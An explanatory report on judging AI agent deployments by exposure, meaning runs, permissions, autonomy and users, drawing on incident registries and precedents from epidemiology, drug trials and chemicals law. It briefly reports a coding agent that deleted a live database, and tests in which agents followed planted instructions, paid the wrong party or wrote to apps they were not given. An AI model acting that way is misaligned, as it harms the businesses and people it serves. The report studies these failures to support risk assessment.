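# Exposure as a risk indicator for early AI agent deployments

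## Exposure, hazard and harm

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code, sending messages or making payments. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and update office records, but there is only a short record of what goes wrong. Until that record is longer, one proposal is to judge deployments by their exposure, meaning the amount of opportunity for harm. Exposure depends on how many agents run, how freely they act, what permissions they have, and how many transactions and people are involved. Whether it is a good guide to risk depends on how often harmful events happen per unit of exposure and how severe they are.

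### An agent that issues refunds

OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* describes an agent as a language model that does the reasoning, a set of instructions, and tools, which are outside functions the model can use to look things up or change them. In one of the guide's examples, an agent that manages orders for a business has one tool that looks up an order's status and another that starts a refund.

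Suppose a customer writes to a shop that a kettle arrived broken. The model outputs a request for the order-status tool with the order number. Ordinary software looks up the order and returns the result to the model, which then outputs a request for the refund tool with an amount. Each of the model's requests is a tool call. A run is everything from the customer's message to the agent's last reply, so it can contain several tool calls.

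Two shops can use the same model but have agents that differ in what they can do and how freely they do it. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), treats these separately. A tool permission is a right to read, change or send something through a given tool. Together, an agent's permissions determine its action space, which is everything it could do with the tools it has. A refund agent that can only read orders has a small action space, and permission to pay out money makes it larger. The autonomy level is how far the agent works without human direction or approval. At the low end of IMDA's scale, a person approves every action, and at the high end, a person only observes, perhaps auditing afterwards. In between, a clerk might approve only refunds above €200.

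### Expected harm as a product

The shop can count its agent's exposure in runs, tool calls, customers or euros refunded. It has to pick one and state it, because the other figures depend on the choice. The hazard rate is the expected number of harmful events per unit of exposure, for instance wrongful refunds per 1,000 runs. Severity is how bad a harmful event is once it happens. Harm is what people or organisations actually lose through those events, in money here, though elsewhere it may be health, privacy or time. The quantities fit together in a simple identity:

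**expected harm = exposure × hazard rate × severity**

Multiplying runs by events per run and by euros per event gives a total in euros. When severity is the average loss per event, this identity is true by definition. A forecast that changes one factor can still be wrong if it assumes the other two stay constant.

Severity includes vulnerability, which is how badly a given event hurts those exposed and how well they can recover. A shop that can recover half of what it wrongly pays out loses less from the same mistake than one that can recover nothing.

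The numbers in the table below are invented. In the first row, the average wrongful refund is €80 and the shop recovers half, which leaves a loss of €40.

| Illustration: one month at the shop | Runs | Wrongful refunds per 1,000 runs | Average loss per wrongful refund | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100,000 | 2 | €40 | €8,000 |
| Twice as many customers write in | 200,000 | 2 | €40 | €16,000 |
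| A new model is easier to fool | 100,000 | 4 | €40 | €16,000 |
| A higher refund limit doubles the average wrongful refund | 100,000 | 2 | €80 | €16,000 |
| The shop can no longer recover anything | 100,000 | 2 | €80 | €16,000 |

Exposure changes only in the second row. In the last row, only vulnerability changes. The agent makes the same mistakes, equally often and for the same amounts, but the shop is less able to absorb them. A manager who saw only the final column could not tell these cases apart, although each needs a different fix.

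Expected harm also depends on the mix of work, which an average loss doesn't show. Suppose 90,000 of the original runs concern cheap goods, with a loss of €20 per wrongful refund, and the other 10,000 concern expensive goods, with a loss of €220. At 2 wrongful refunds per 1,000 runs, expected harm is again €8,000. If the shop adds another 100,000 runs, all for cheap goods, exposure doubles but expected harm rises only to €12,000, because average severity falls.

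The three-way split is older than AI agents. Nilsson (2004), in *Traffic Safety Dimensions and the Power Model*, described road safety in terms of exposure, risk and consequence. Connected Automated Driving's *Traffic safety*, a reference page on automated vehicles, lists the same three as the factors behind deaths and injuries. "Risk" in both sources corresponds roughly to the hazard rate.

Disaster specialists use similar words differently, which often causes confusion. In PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk*, a United Nations primer, the hazard is the dangerous process itself, such as a flood, and exposure means that people and property are in places where it can strike. Vulnerability is a separate component, which UNDRR's *Definition* (2017), from the UN's disaster-risk office, defines as the conditions that make people, assets or systems more susceptible to a hazard's impacts.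 A flood comes from outside the town it hits, whereas an agent's activity is itself the source of danger. It therefore makes sense to count that activity as exposure and to let severity account for differences between the people it reaches.

### What an incident count mixes together

Counts of reported incidents don't directly measure how risky agents are, because the number of reports is the product of exposure, the hazard rate, and the share of harmful events that somebody notices and reports. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) say that these factors confound raw counts where no law requires reporting. They conclude that incident databases cannot measure risk without further data on how widely systems are used and how often people report their failures.

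A doubling of reports about refund agents could mean that the agents fail twice as often, that twice as many are running, or that journalists are twice as likely to report a failure. Reports can also double while each run becomes safer, if runs triple, the hazard rate falls by a third and reporting habits stay the same.

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, worked through a real case of this kind, about chatbots rather than agents. They estimated how many conversations between US users and chatbots about suicide or self-harm were harmful, meaning that the chatbot encouraged it or failed to discourage it. Matching records in the AI Incident Database, a public collection built from news reports, rose from two for 2024 to twelve for 2025. The estimated number of harmful conversations rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million,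 while the total number of conversations about suicide or self-harm rose from about 4 million to 12 million. On those figures, the share of these conversations that were harmful fell from about 60% to 33% while the number of records rose sixfold.

The fall is less certain than the arithmetic makes it look. Mengesha and colleagues estimated the number of harmful conversations by multiplying all relevant conversations by the share of bad replies that OpenAI had published for its own models. They applied that share to every company's chatbot, so the estimated fall assumes that other companies' chatbots improved as much as OpenAI's. After allowing for uncertainty, they gave a weight of about 59% to the interpretation that use grows and harm per use falls, but the twelve records alone could not have supported even that estimate.

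*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), the fullest public list for agents, shows how strongly the reporting factor can act. It contains 487 public records of agent-related events from 2022 to 2026. Some describe real losses, such as a coding agent on the software platform Replit that reportedly deleted a live database in July 2025. Others describe a weakness that researchers demonstrated before anyone was known to have suffered from it. Disclosures of such weaknesses and research demonstrations make up 285 of the records, only 5 of which involved actual harm.

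Of the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself acted, 81 (24%) involved actual harm. That percentage is a poor measure of how often agents do damage, because it depends on which publishers are included. It rose to 31% when Kumar and colleagues excluded the website that had contributed the most records, and to 40% when they excluded the ten largest sources. The registry also gives an attack campaign one record however many victims it had, so its counts omit severity as well as exposure. Kumar and colleagues therefore decline to estimate failure rates from them.

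Reporting delays add a further distortion. Abraham and colleagues found a mean delay of 170 days for 75 incidents with automated vehicles in the AI Incident Database. If reports about agents were as slow, a shop that changed its model every few months would often read about a version it no longer used. Some events may never reach a public list unless the company involved looks for them, as AI laboratories did when they found incidents in their own logs in 2026.

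### The denominator problem

The natural fix is to divide harms by exposure, but this is difficult to do, a difficulty called the denominator problem. In *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, Santoro (2026) explains that a rate needs a numerator, the count of observed harms, and a denominator, the number of opportunities for those harms to occur. Santoro argues that without the denominator, a doubling of reported harms could reflect more failures, better reporting, better detection or simply more deployment, and that these call for quite different policies.

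Santoro came to the problem while advising a project that joins the AI Incident Database with two research groups. People from the same organisations wrote both monitoring papers, so the agreement among these sources should count as one line of argument. Kumar and colleagues, working from a separate collection, encountered the same missing denominator.

Santoro treats automated vehicles as an exception because regulators can calculate crashes per million miles. In hiring, each decision that AI shapes is an opportunity for unfair treatment, but nobody is required to count those decisions. Santoro cites an estimate that 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applicants, but this measures how many companies use the software rather than how many decisions AI shapes.

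Healthcare is harder still, because there are several reasonable things to count. Santoro sets out three candidates:

- **The model inference**, meaning every output the system produces, whether or not a clinician sees it. This captures all the activity, but one hospital stay can trigger hundreds of outputs, and current health records cannot trace which of them contributed to an injury.
- **The AI-assisted clinical decision**, in which the system makes a recommendation and a clinician responds. This is close to the moment at which AI affects care, and better logging would make it countable. Most electronic records do not yet flag it.
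- **The patient encounter involving AI**, which hospitals can approximate from data they already hold. It gives a visit in which AI did something trivial the same weight as one in which it drove the main judgement.

The injury rate depends on the denominator. Suppose a hospital has ten injuries over 1,000,000 inferences, 50,000 assisted decisions and 10,000 encounters. That is one injury per 100,000 inferences, per 5,000 assisted decisions or per 1,000 encounters. Comparisons between hospitals can also mislead. A second hospital with the same patients and the same ten injuries would look ten times safer per inference if its software produced ten times as many background outputs. Similarly, if a new version of the refund agent checks every order three times, its wrongful refunds per tool call will drop even if customers and the shop see no improvement.

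Even with a good denominator, a harm rate can't show how much harm the AI system added, because patients also come to harm in care without AI. Only a comparison with such care could show that. A single average can also hide a group that fares much worse, so Santoro wants healthcare denominators broken down by race, gender, insurance status and clinical pathway.

### Five proposed indicators

An exposure indicator is an exposure measure used to rank deployments by risk, cap losses or trigger scrutiny. Five measures could serve as indicators for agents.

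| Indicator | Unit | Factor it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment breadth | Agents running, or organisations using them | Exposure |
| Autonomy level | A step on a graded scale | Exposure to actions nobody reviews, mixed with the hazard rate |
| Tool permissions | Rights to read, change or send, counted per tool | Exposure through a larger action space, mixed with the hazard rate and severity |
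| Transaction volume | Transactions or euros per month | Exposure |
| Population affected | People | Exposure |

Autonomy and permissions are hard to classify. IMDA assesses risk by likelihood and impact. It lists an agent's autonomy under likelihood, reasoning that a more autonomous agent is less predictable and so more prone to error. In the terms used above, this means autonomy affects the hazard rate. IMDA lists the scope of the agent's actions, its access to sensitive data and the reversibility of its actions under impact, which is severity. It lists access to external systems under both. Such access makes a harmful event more likely because an agent that reads the open web can encounter hidden instructions planted by an attacker. It can also make the event worse, since an agent that sends data out can leak it or disrupt someone else's service.

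OpenAI similarly advises developers to rate each tool as low, medium or high risk according to whether it can change anything, whether the change is reversible, what account permissions it needs and how much money is at stake. It also recommends human oversight of large refunds until developers are more confident in the agent. None of the rating criteria depends on how often the agent uses the tool, so a refund tool gets the same rating in a shop with ten orders a day as in one with ten thousand.

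A single change to the refund agent can affect both the hazard rate and exposure. If the shop stops asking a clerk to approve each payment, the hazard rate may rise because nobody catches the mistakes the clerk used to catch. Exposure may also rise because the agent can work through the night without waiting for approval. If losses then double, the higher autonomy level does not show which factor was responsible, and the shop would need its run counts and error rate to find out. The shop also cannot put the autonomy level into the identity as a number, because step four on a scale of human involvement is not twice step two.

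## The argument for judging agents by exposure

Inspectors, insurers and managers who have to decide now which agents deserve attention can use exposure figures, which don't depend on anyone admitting a failure and can be available from an agent's first day. Recorded incidents partly reflect who reports. Companies with mature disclosure programmes appear more often in the registry that Kumar and colleagues built, so ranking companies by number of incidents could put some of the most open ones near the top. How much people should rely on exposure figures depends on what they use them for.

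### Four uses of exposure

The most modest use of exposure is as a denominator. Dividing the shop's wrongful refunds by the number of runs gives a hazard rate. This works only if the runs are the occasions on which those refunds could have gone wrong, and if the shop finds most of the wrongful refunds. The shop doesn't have to assume beforehand how dangerous the agent is, because the rate estimates that. The calculation requires recorded harms, though, so it is of little help in the first months.

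Exposure can also cap the possible loss. If the refund agent pays from an account that never holds more than €5,000, and the shop tops it up once a day, the agent cannot wrongly pay out more than €5,000 between top-ups, whatever the hazard rate. But the limit has to hold in practice and cover every kind of loss that matters. An agent that can also read the customer database could leak it, and the account limit does not cap that loss.

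Exposure can be used to select which services get closer scrutiny. According to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, ChatGPT became a "very large online search engine" on 31 August 2026 because it had declared at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. The designation required no finding that ChatGPT was dangerous. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with extra duties, including assessing and reducing the risks from the service.

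The EU's AI Act uses some of the indicators proposed for agents similarly, to help decide which general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" and so carry extra duties. Annex XIII, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists a model's level of autonomy, the tools it has access to and its number of registered end-users. It also presumes a high impact on the EU market once a model is available to 10,000 registered business users. Recital 111, an explanatory passage of the act, calls for an overall assessment of such criteria. In its answers to common questions, the European Commission adds that autonomy or tool use can be decisive for the models inside agents.

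A trigger for closer inspection works if few dangerous deployments fall below its threshold and inspectors have the capacity to examine some harmless ones above it. Inspection can then correct false alarms. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), a paper on the computing power used to train models, notes that many sectors use easily measured quantities as first filters.

The EU's data protection law requires an impact assessment from anyone who processes personal data "on a large scale", which most member states define by the number of people concerned. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) similarly accepts training compute as a first filter, but rejects it as a direct basis for high-stakes decisions because compute is so far removed from risk. Thresholds that miss risky cases are the bigger worry. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), commissioned by the state's governor,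 cautions that thresholds based on a developer's size could overlook small companies with influential models, such as China's DeepSeek.

Ranking deployments is the use of exposure that relies most on it tracking expected harm. An inspector who can visit only ten of a thousand deployments, and picks the ten with the most runs, assumes those ten have the most expected harm. If that assumption is wrong, no second stage corrects it, because nobody visits the other 990.

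### The case for ranking

The argument that exposure can rank deployments by risk, meaning here by expected harm, has four premises:

1. Harm needs an opportunity.
2. People can count the opportunities before the harms appear.
3. Hazard rates and severity do not vary so much between deployments, or fall so steeply as exposure rises, that they undo the ranking.
4. The count stays honest once decisions depend on it.

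If all of this holds, ranking by exposure approximates ranking by risk. This is appealing for new technology because people can look up its exposure before anyone knows its risk.

Harm requires an opportunity, but people may count the wrong opportunities. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) reports tests in which researchers planted a cue, a piece of text that could lead an agent into a particular failure, and recorded whether the agent encountered it. The tests included about 33,000 runs for each kind of failure.

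| Planted hazard | Runs in which the cue reached the agent | Failures when it did | Failures when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority (for example, paying the wrong party) | 74.2% | 47.6% | 7.1% |
| Boundary (for example, writing to an app the agent was not given) | 59.9% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| Injection (planted instructions) | 53.4% | 20.4% | 0.2% |

Counting every run as an exposure to injection would overstate the opportunities, since the agent never encountered the planted text in almost half of the runs. Counting only the runs in which it did would miss some failures of other kinds, since on these figures about one in nine boundary failures happened without the cue. There was still an opportunity for those failures, because an agent that can write to apps can pick the wrong one unprompted. The premise therefore holds if the unit of exposure is broad enough for the harm in question.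 A single count will seldom suit both kinds of failure, so boundary failures might be measured against runs with write access, and injection against runs in which the agent reads outside text.

Exposure is hard to count in advance. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 widely used agents, reports that basic questions, including who develops the most impactful agents, still have no clear answer. *The California Report* adds that a model's effects on the public become measurable only after release, and that its developer may not know them even then, especially if others can download the model. Insurers often use a customer's size or revenue instead. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) calls these proxies crude, since one firm may occasionally run an internal bot that summarises documents while another runs fleets of customer-service agents.

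Exposure can be counted, but mostly by companies with access to the logs, so model suppliers are better placed to do it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions between people and agents, both in the company's coding agent, Claude Code, and through the interface that other developers' software uses. Trout and colleagues suggest that suppliers could also give insurers figures on which tools an agent calls and how often it takes high-impact actions such as payments. A deployer can still list an agent's permissions before the first run.

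Even they have to decide whom to count. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that the 159.1 million EU users reported for ChatGPT's search function are only some of its users there, because the chat interface does not necessarily search the web. This made no difference to the trigger, since both figures are far above 45 million, but the choice could move a service several places in a ranking.

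### How much hazard rates may vary

Even a perfect count of opportunities ranks risk badly if deployments differ enough in how often an opportunity goes wrong, and there is reason to think they differ a lot. Trout and colleagues describe two voice agents for financial advice that look much alike to an insurer but carry vastly different remaining risk if only one has robust output filters and human oversight. They also cite an experiment in which researchers tried to extract copyrighted texts from different companies' models. The results varied greatly between models of similar ability and age, apparently because of safeguards. Models also differ greatly in tests of misbehaviour.

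How much variation is too much? With severity held fixed, the question has an exact answer. Risk is then proportional to exposure times the hazard rate, and logarithms turn the product into a sum:

**log risk = log exposure + log hazard rate + a constant**

The constant is the same for every deployment, so it has no effect on the ranking. The rest needs four symbols:

- **r** is the correlation between log exposure and log risk across the deployments. At 1, exposure ranks them perfectly, and at 0, it has no linear relation to their risk.
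- **σE** is the standard deviation of log exposure, a measure of how widely exposure varies between deployments.
- **σh** is the standard deviation of the log hazard rate.
- **ρ** is the correlation between log exposure and the log hazard rate. It is negative if heavily used agents tend to fail less often per use.

A correlation is a covariance divided by the two standard deviations. The covariance of log exposure with log risk is σE² (its covariance with itself) plus ρσEσh (its covariance with the log hazard rate). The variance of log risk is σE² + σh² + 2ρσEσh. Dividing, and cancelling one σE, gives:

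**r = (σE + ρσh) / √(σE² + σh² + 2ρσEσh)**

The table shows the formula's results for invented values. In base-10 logarithms, a standard deviation of 1 corresponds to a factor of ten, and 2 to a factor of a hundred. The last column gives the chance that the more exposed of two randomly chosen deployments is also the riskier one. This chance equals ½ + arcsin(r)/π if the logarithms follow a joint normal distribution.

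| Illustration | σE | σh | ρ | r | Chance of picking the riskier of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure varies more than hazard rates | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.89 | 85% |
| Hazard rates vary more than exposure | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.45 | 65% |
| As above, but heavily used agents are safer | 1 | 2 | −0.5 | 0 | 50% |
| As above, but heavily used agents are less safe | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.76 | 77% |

In the third row, an inspector who ranks agents by exposure does no better than chance. A deployment with ten times the exposure typically has a tenth of the hazard rate, so the two cancel. With a stronger negative correlation, agents with more exposure tend to be less risky. At ρ = −0.8, for example, r is −0.45.

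In reality, severity varies. The formula still works if σh describes the loss per unit of exposure, which is the hazard rate times severity. Variation in severity usually makes the ranking worse. If severity in the first row also varied by a factor of ten, independently of everything else, r would drop from 0.89 to 0.82.

The result also depends on which deployments the inspector compares. Across all agents, from a pilot with fifty users to a service with millions, exposure varies so much that it may well outweigh the differences in hazard rates. Refund agents at shops of similar size might differ in exposure by only a factor of two or three, while their safeguards differ as much as those of agents in general. Exposure could therefore be useful for separating large deployments from tiny ones but nearly useless for choosing among those shops.

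The sign of ρ is harder to guess. It could be negative because people trust safer agents with more work. A shop whose agent has handled 100,000 orders without trouble will probably give it the next 100,000, partly because harm-free use is evidence of safety. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, a news article on Anthropic's study, reports that experienced users let the agent work for long periods without approving each step, but also interrupt it more often during complex tasks. Users who give the agent more unsupervised work may therefore also be more skilled at supervising it. This makes a negative ρ plausible, but it doesn't show how large ρ is, because approvals and interruptions don't measure the hazard rate.

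The pattern over time is similar. Trout and colleagues built one index of AI incidents and another of AI use. From 2023 to 2025, use grew about 19-fold and incidents less than fourfold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. They call the incident index a weak measure, since it combines news reports, lawsuits and companies' moderation figures, and there are only three yearly data points. A trend over time also can't show whether larger deployments are safer than smaller ones in any one year.

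On the other hand, careless deployers may give their agents more exposure. A firm that never reviews access rights might give its agent broad permissions, let it run unattended and put it in front of every customer, all without much testing. Such firms may be common. In a Deloitte survey cited by Trout and colleagues, only one business in five reported a mature model for governing autonomous agents. If this effect dominates, ρ is positive and exposure ranks risk better than it would if hazard rates were unrelated to exposure. Finding out whether it does would require exposure and harm figures for the same deployments.

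Defenders of exposure can also respond by no longer ranking agents by exposure alone. The pricing formula that Trout and colleagues propose for insurers starts by multiplying severity, probability and usage. Until claims data mature, they would estimate the probability by testing how often each system fails in simulated use.

### Keeping the count honest

A ranking also has to stay reliable once people use it to make decisions. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) cites Goodhart's law, an adage from economics that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. People will game a metric once they know that consequential decisions depend on it, and with agents this would be easy. A company could log a whole day's work as one run, spread one deployment over several subsidiaries, or pause its agents during the count, much as some banks shrink their reported size around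 reporting dates. It could also decide that the rule doesn't apply to it. *The California Report* cites an earlier AI policy in New York as a warning of what can happen when companies determine for themselves whether they are in scope.

Misreporting damages the ranking in the same way as a negative ρ. A company that reports a tenth of its runs appears to have a tenth of its true exposure and ten times its true hazard rate per run, while its actual harm stays the same. If some companies do this and others don't, low reported exposure is associated with high hazard per reported run, even if true exposure and hazard are unrelated. For example, in the favourable case above, misreporting that varies by a factor of ten, independently of true exposure and hazard, lowers r from 0.89 to 0.80, and a factor of a hundred lowers it to 0.63.

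It would be worse still if the most dangerous deployers hid the most. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), a mathematical treatment, finds that the relationship between the goal and the proxy's error can be very important when people optimise the proxy. The proxy's tail, its behaviour at extreme values, also seems to determine whether Goodhart's law applies. An inspector who visits only the top ten deployments relies on those extreme values.

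The natural defence is to check the count in several ways. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) derives a bound on gaming from the number of independent checks, on the assumption that a false claim pays only if no check detects it. If check k detects a false claim with probability sₖ, the share of claims that can be profitably false is at most:

**(1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − sₖ)**

Three checks that each catch half of all false claims would bring the limit down to 12.5%. The theorem concerns AI agents' claims about their own work, but the same arithmetic applies to companies if its assumptions hold for them. A regulator could compare a shop's run count with the model supplier's logs and the payment company's records. The checks have to be independent. If the shop copies its figure from the supplier's dashboard, its count and the supplier's logs are really one source. The penalty for a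 detected lie also has to be at least as large as the gain from lying.

### Validity and the choice of unit

Three kinds of validity from psychological testing are useful here. Construct validity is how well a number measures what its users think it measures, for example whether the number of runs captures the opportunities for a wrongful refund. Predictive validity is how well an indicator measured now forecasts harm observed later. Incremental validity is how much the indicator improves a forecast that already uses other information.

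The correlation r describes how well exposure tracks expected harm. Exposure will usually correlate less strongly with the harm that later occurs, because chance determines which rare events happen. But even an indicator with no predictive validity by itself can have considerable incremental validity alongside a good test of the hazard rate. In the row of the table where r is 0, the hazard rate alone accounts for three quarters of the variance in log risk, and adding exposure accounts for the remaining quarter.

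In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) are mainly concerned with construct validity. They argue that people often read data collected for monitoring or legal compliance as if they had been designed to compare systems. Their main example is automated driving. Companies testing automated vehicles in California had to report their test miles and their disengagements, which are occasions when the automated system stops driving or the test driver takes over. Dividing one by the other makes it tempting to rank the companies, although the state's motor vehicle department does not present the reports as comparisons.

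Each company chose its own vehicles, routes and conditions, and the historical reports left out testing on private roads and outside California. A company that tested on quiet roads could have fewer disengagements per mile than one that tested in dense traffic, even with worse software. The rate measures how often disengagements occurred in the testing each company chose, not whose system would be safer on the same road.

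Lin and colleagues call one version of this problem exposure mismatch, and summarise it as "the denominator defines the question". The example below uses invented figures for refund agents to show how this can reverse a comparison.

| Illustration: one month | Shop A | Shop B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Refunds paid | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Wrongful refunds | 200 | 100 |
| Wrongful refunds per 1,000 runs | 2 | 1 |
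| Wrongful refunds per 1,000 refunds paid | 20 | 50 |

Shop B's agent mostly answers questions about deliveries. It makes half as many payment errors per run as shop A's agent, but two and a half times as many per refund. The rate per run is right for estimating how many payment errors another thousand customer messages will produce, if the mix of messages stays the same. A manager considering whether to let the agent handle more refunds needs the rate per refund. The choice of unit also changes a ranking by exposure alone, because the shops have the same number of runs but shop A pays five times as many refunds.

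Even with the right denominator, figures may not be comparable, because they may come from different operating conditions or one company may log events that another ignores. Lin and colleagues therefore propose an "evaluation contract", which sets the terms of a comparison before anyone interprets the data. It specifies the capability in question, the unit of opportunity, the conditions to which the claim applies, how events are recorded, who has access to the data and who chooses the comparison. They present it as a concept that nobody has yet turned into working procedures, and they leave open how well it transfers from driving to other AI systems.

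One difficulty will certainly transfer to agents, which is that the company running a system usually has both the best exposure data and an interest in the result. Lin and colleagues would keep such companies involved, since outsiders often cannot make a meaningful comparison without them, but would require open methods and encourage outside audits and replication. They also want developers to plan for evaluation before deployment, because exposure that nobody logged may be impossible to reconstruct. If shop B wants to know next year whether its agent has become safer per refund, it has to start counting refunds separately from runs now.

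## Exposure measures in epidemiology, medicines and chemicals

Some researchers now apply epidemiological methods to AI incident databases. Epidemiologists have long had to choose units of exposure and work with poor exposure records. Drug and chemical regulators have written exposure into law and guidance, in some cases before anyone knew what harm to expect.

### Person-time

A wrongful refund happens during a run, so runs are a natural unit for it. Illness is different because it can begin at any moment. Epidemiologists therefore add up the time that each person spends at risk, and the total is person-time, usually in person-years. Four people whom researchers follow for two years, two years, one year and six months contribute 5.5 person-years. Dividing new cases by this total gives the incidence rate:

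**incidence rate = new cases / person-time at risk**

A hazard rate with time as the unit of exposure allows a fair comparison between groups that researchers followed for different lengths of time. Someone who leaves a study early counts only for the time before leaving. For an agent that monitors a mailbox day and night, hours of operation may be a better unit than runs.

Person-time treats every hour as equally dangerous, which can hide risks that depend on how long each person is exposed. A thousand people followed for a year and 12,000 people followed for a month both add up to 1,000 person-years, but only the first group can reveal a side effect that takes six months to appear. Similarly, a thousand agents that each run for an hour would not reveal a fault that develops over weeks, such as errors slowly building up in a stored customer file.

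### Contact and dose

*A harmonized chemical monitoring database for support of exposure assessments* defines chemical exposure as the degree of contact between a chemical and a person or other target. The dose is the amount absorbed. Two workers can handle the same solvent for the same hour and absorb different amounts because one has broken skin. People also break down and excrete chemicals at different speeds. *Integrating Monitoring and Biomonitoring Data with Mechanistic Models* therefore separates external exposure from internal exposure, and notes that complete measurements of chemicals in air, water, food, dust and products are rare.

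Counts of users and runs measure contact with an agent. A customer who asks a shop's agent about opening hours and a customer whose account the agent closes by mistake each count as one user, although only the second received much of a dose. Counts of payments made, records changed and messages sent come closer to measuring dose, but they are harder to collect because the shop has to log what each tool call did, not only that it happened.

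### What misclassified exposure does

Researchers often have to sort people into high- and low-exposure groups using incomplete records, so some people are put in the wrong group. This usually makes exposure look less important than it is.

Suppose one group of deployments has 4 harmful events per 1,000 runs, and a second group with equally many runs has 1. The first group's agents can pay out money without approval and the second group's cannot. If the records put 20% of each group in the other, the recorded rates become:

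- **High-exposure group:** 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 1 = 3.4
- **Low-exposure group:** 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6

The true ratio is 4, but the estimated ratio is about 2.1. More records of the same quality don't help, because they only make the estimate of the wrong ratio more precise.

| Illustration: share of each group in the wrong place | Recorded rate, high exposure | Recorded rate, low exposure | Ratio |
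|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| 10% | 3.7 | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| 20% | 3.4 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| 30% | 3.1 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 |

The distortion is worse when few deployments are highly exposed. If the high-exposure group accounts for a tenth of all runs, the same 20% error reduces the ratio to about 1.8, because most of the runs recorded as high-exposure are actually low-exposure. This could easily happen with agents if few have broad permissions and nobody has checked the permission lists recently.

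All of this assumes that the errors are unrelated to whether harm occurred. But people look for a cause after an accident, which can affect how they classify exposure. If investigators wrongly recorded broad permissions for a fifth of the harmful events in the low-exposure group, and classified every other run correctly, the recorded rates would be 4.2 and 0.8, and the ratio would rise to more than 5. It is safer to record an agent's permissions before anything goes wrong.

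### Harm-free exposure as evidence

A long record without harm is evidence that the hazard rate is low, and it is possible to calculate how low. If each of n independent runs goes wrong with probability p, the chance that none does is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%. For small p, this is −ln(0.05)/n, and since −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3:

**95% upper bound on the hazard rate ≈ 3/n**

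After 30,000 runs without a harmful event, the upper bound on the rate of harmful events is 3 in 30,000, or 1 in 10,000. If the true rate were higher, a record this long with no harmful events would occur less than 5% of the time. At 100,000 runs a month, a rate equal to the bound would still mean an average of ten harmful events a month.

The calculation also assumes that the shop notices every harmful event. If it notices only a tenth of them, 30,000 runs without a noticed harmful event show only that noticed events are rarer than 1 in 10,000. Harmful events of all kinds could be as common as 1 in 1,000, or a hundred a month. A shop that doesn't know what share it notices can't calculate the bound. It could estimate the share by adding some faulty refunds to the records and counting how many its auditors find.

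Independence is a strong assumption too. If the 30,000 runs consist of 300 kinds of request, each repeated 100 times, and the agent always handles a given kind the same way, there are only 300 independent trials and the bound is 1 in 100.

The same formula shows why rapid growth is worrying. Multiplying the bound by the number of planned runs gives the most harmful events that the clean record leaves plausible:

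**upper bound on expected events ≈ 3 × planned runs / clean past runs**

Of two agents that are each about to handle a million runs, one with 1,000 clean runs behind it could cause up to 3,000 harmful events, while one with a million clean runs could be expected to cause at most three. A ranking by planned runs alone would rank them equally.

### How many patients a new medicine needs

Drug regulators use this reasoning when they decide how many people should take a medicine before approval. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH Topic E 1 Population Exposure* (1995), a guideline shared with Japan and the United States, covers medicines that people will take for more than six months for conditions that are not life-threatening. The agency's page *ICH E1 Population exposure* still lists it as the version in force.

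The guideline anticipates that about 1,500 patients in total will take the drug, including those who take it only briefly. Japan accepts 500 to 1,500 because it requires monitoring after a drug goes on sale. Usually 300 to 600 should take the drug for six months, which is long enough to see whether the more common side effects become more or less frequent. At least 100 should take it for a year. If none of those 100 has a serious side effect, the guideline accepts this as reasonable assurance that no more than 3% of patients would have one within a year, which matches the 3/n bound for n = 100.

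These numbers are small, and according to the guideline, trials are not expected to characterise side effects that occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 patients. A side effect that occurs in 1 in 10,000 patients has an 86% chance of not appearing among 1,500 patients, yet it would harm about a hundred people if a million took the drug.

Separate minimums for six months and a year of treatment prevent a company from replacing year-long treatments with a larger number of short ones, which a person-time total would allow. The guideline says most side effects first occur within a few months, but some serious ones may occur only after six months. It also calls for more data when animal studies or related drugs raise concern, the benefit is small, or the evidence of benefit relies on a substitute for the outcome patients care about. A placebo group shows how much illness to expect without the drug.

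### Chemicals by the tonne

Chemicals are the closest precedent for judging agents by exposure, because many came into wide use before anyone had tested them properly. Wambaugh (2019) notes in *The Systematic Empirical Evaluation of Models (SEEM) framework* that when the main US chemicals law took effect, it let thousands of chemicals already on the market stay there without assessment.

Under REACH, the European Union's chemicals regulation, how much a company must find out about a substance depends on the quantity. Labcorp's *Understanding Annexes VII-X* sets out the four tonnage bands, each with its own annex of required information. REACHonline's *Annex VI* explains that a company reaching a higher band must meet that band's requirements as well as those of the lower bands.

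| Tonnes per year | Information required | Further duties |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | Annex VII | None from the higher bands |
| 10–100 | Annexes VII and VIII | A chemical safety report |
| 100–1,000 | Annexes VII to IX | The report, and official permission before new Annex IX tests |
| Over 1,000 | Annexes VII to X | The report, and official permission before new Annex IX or X tests |

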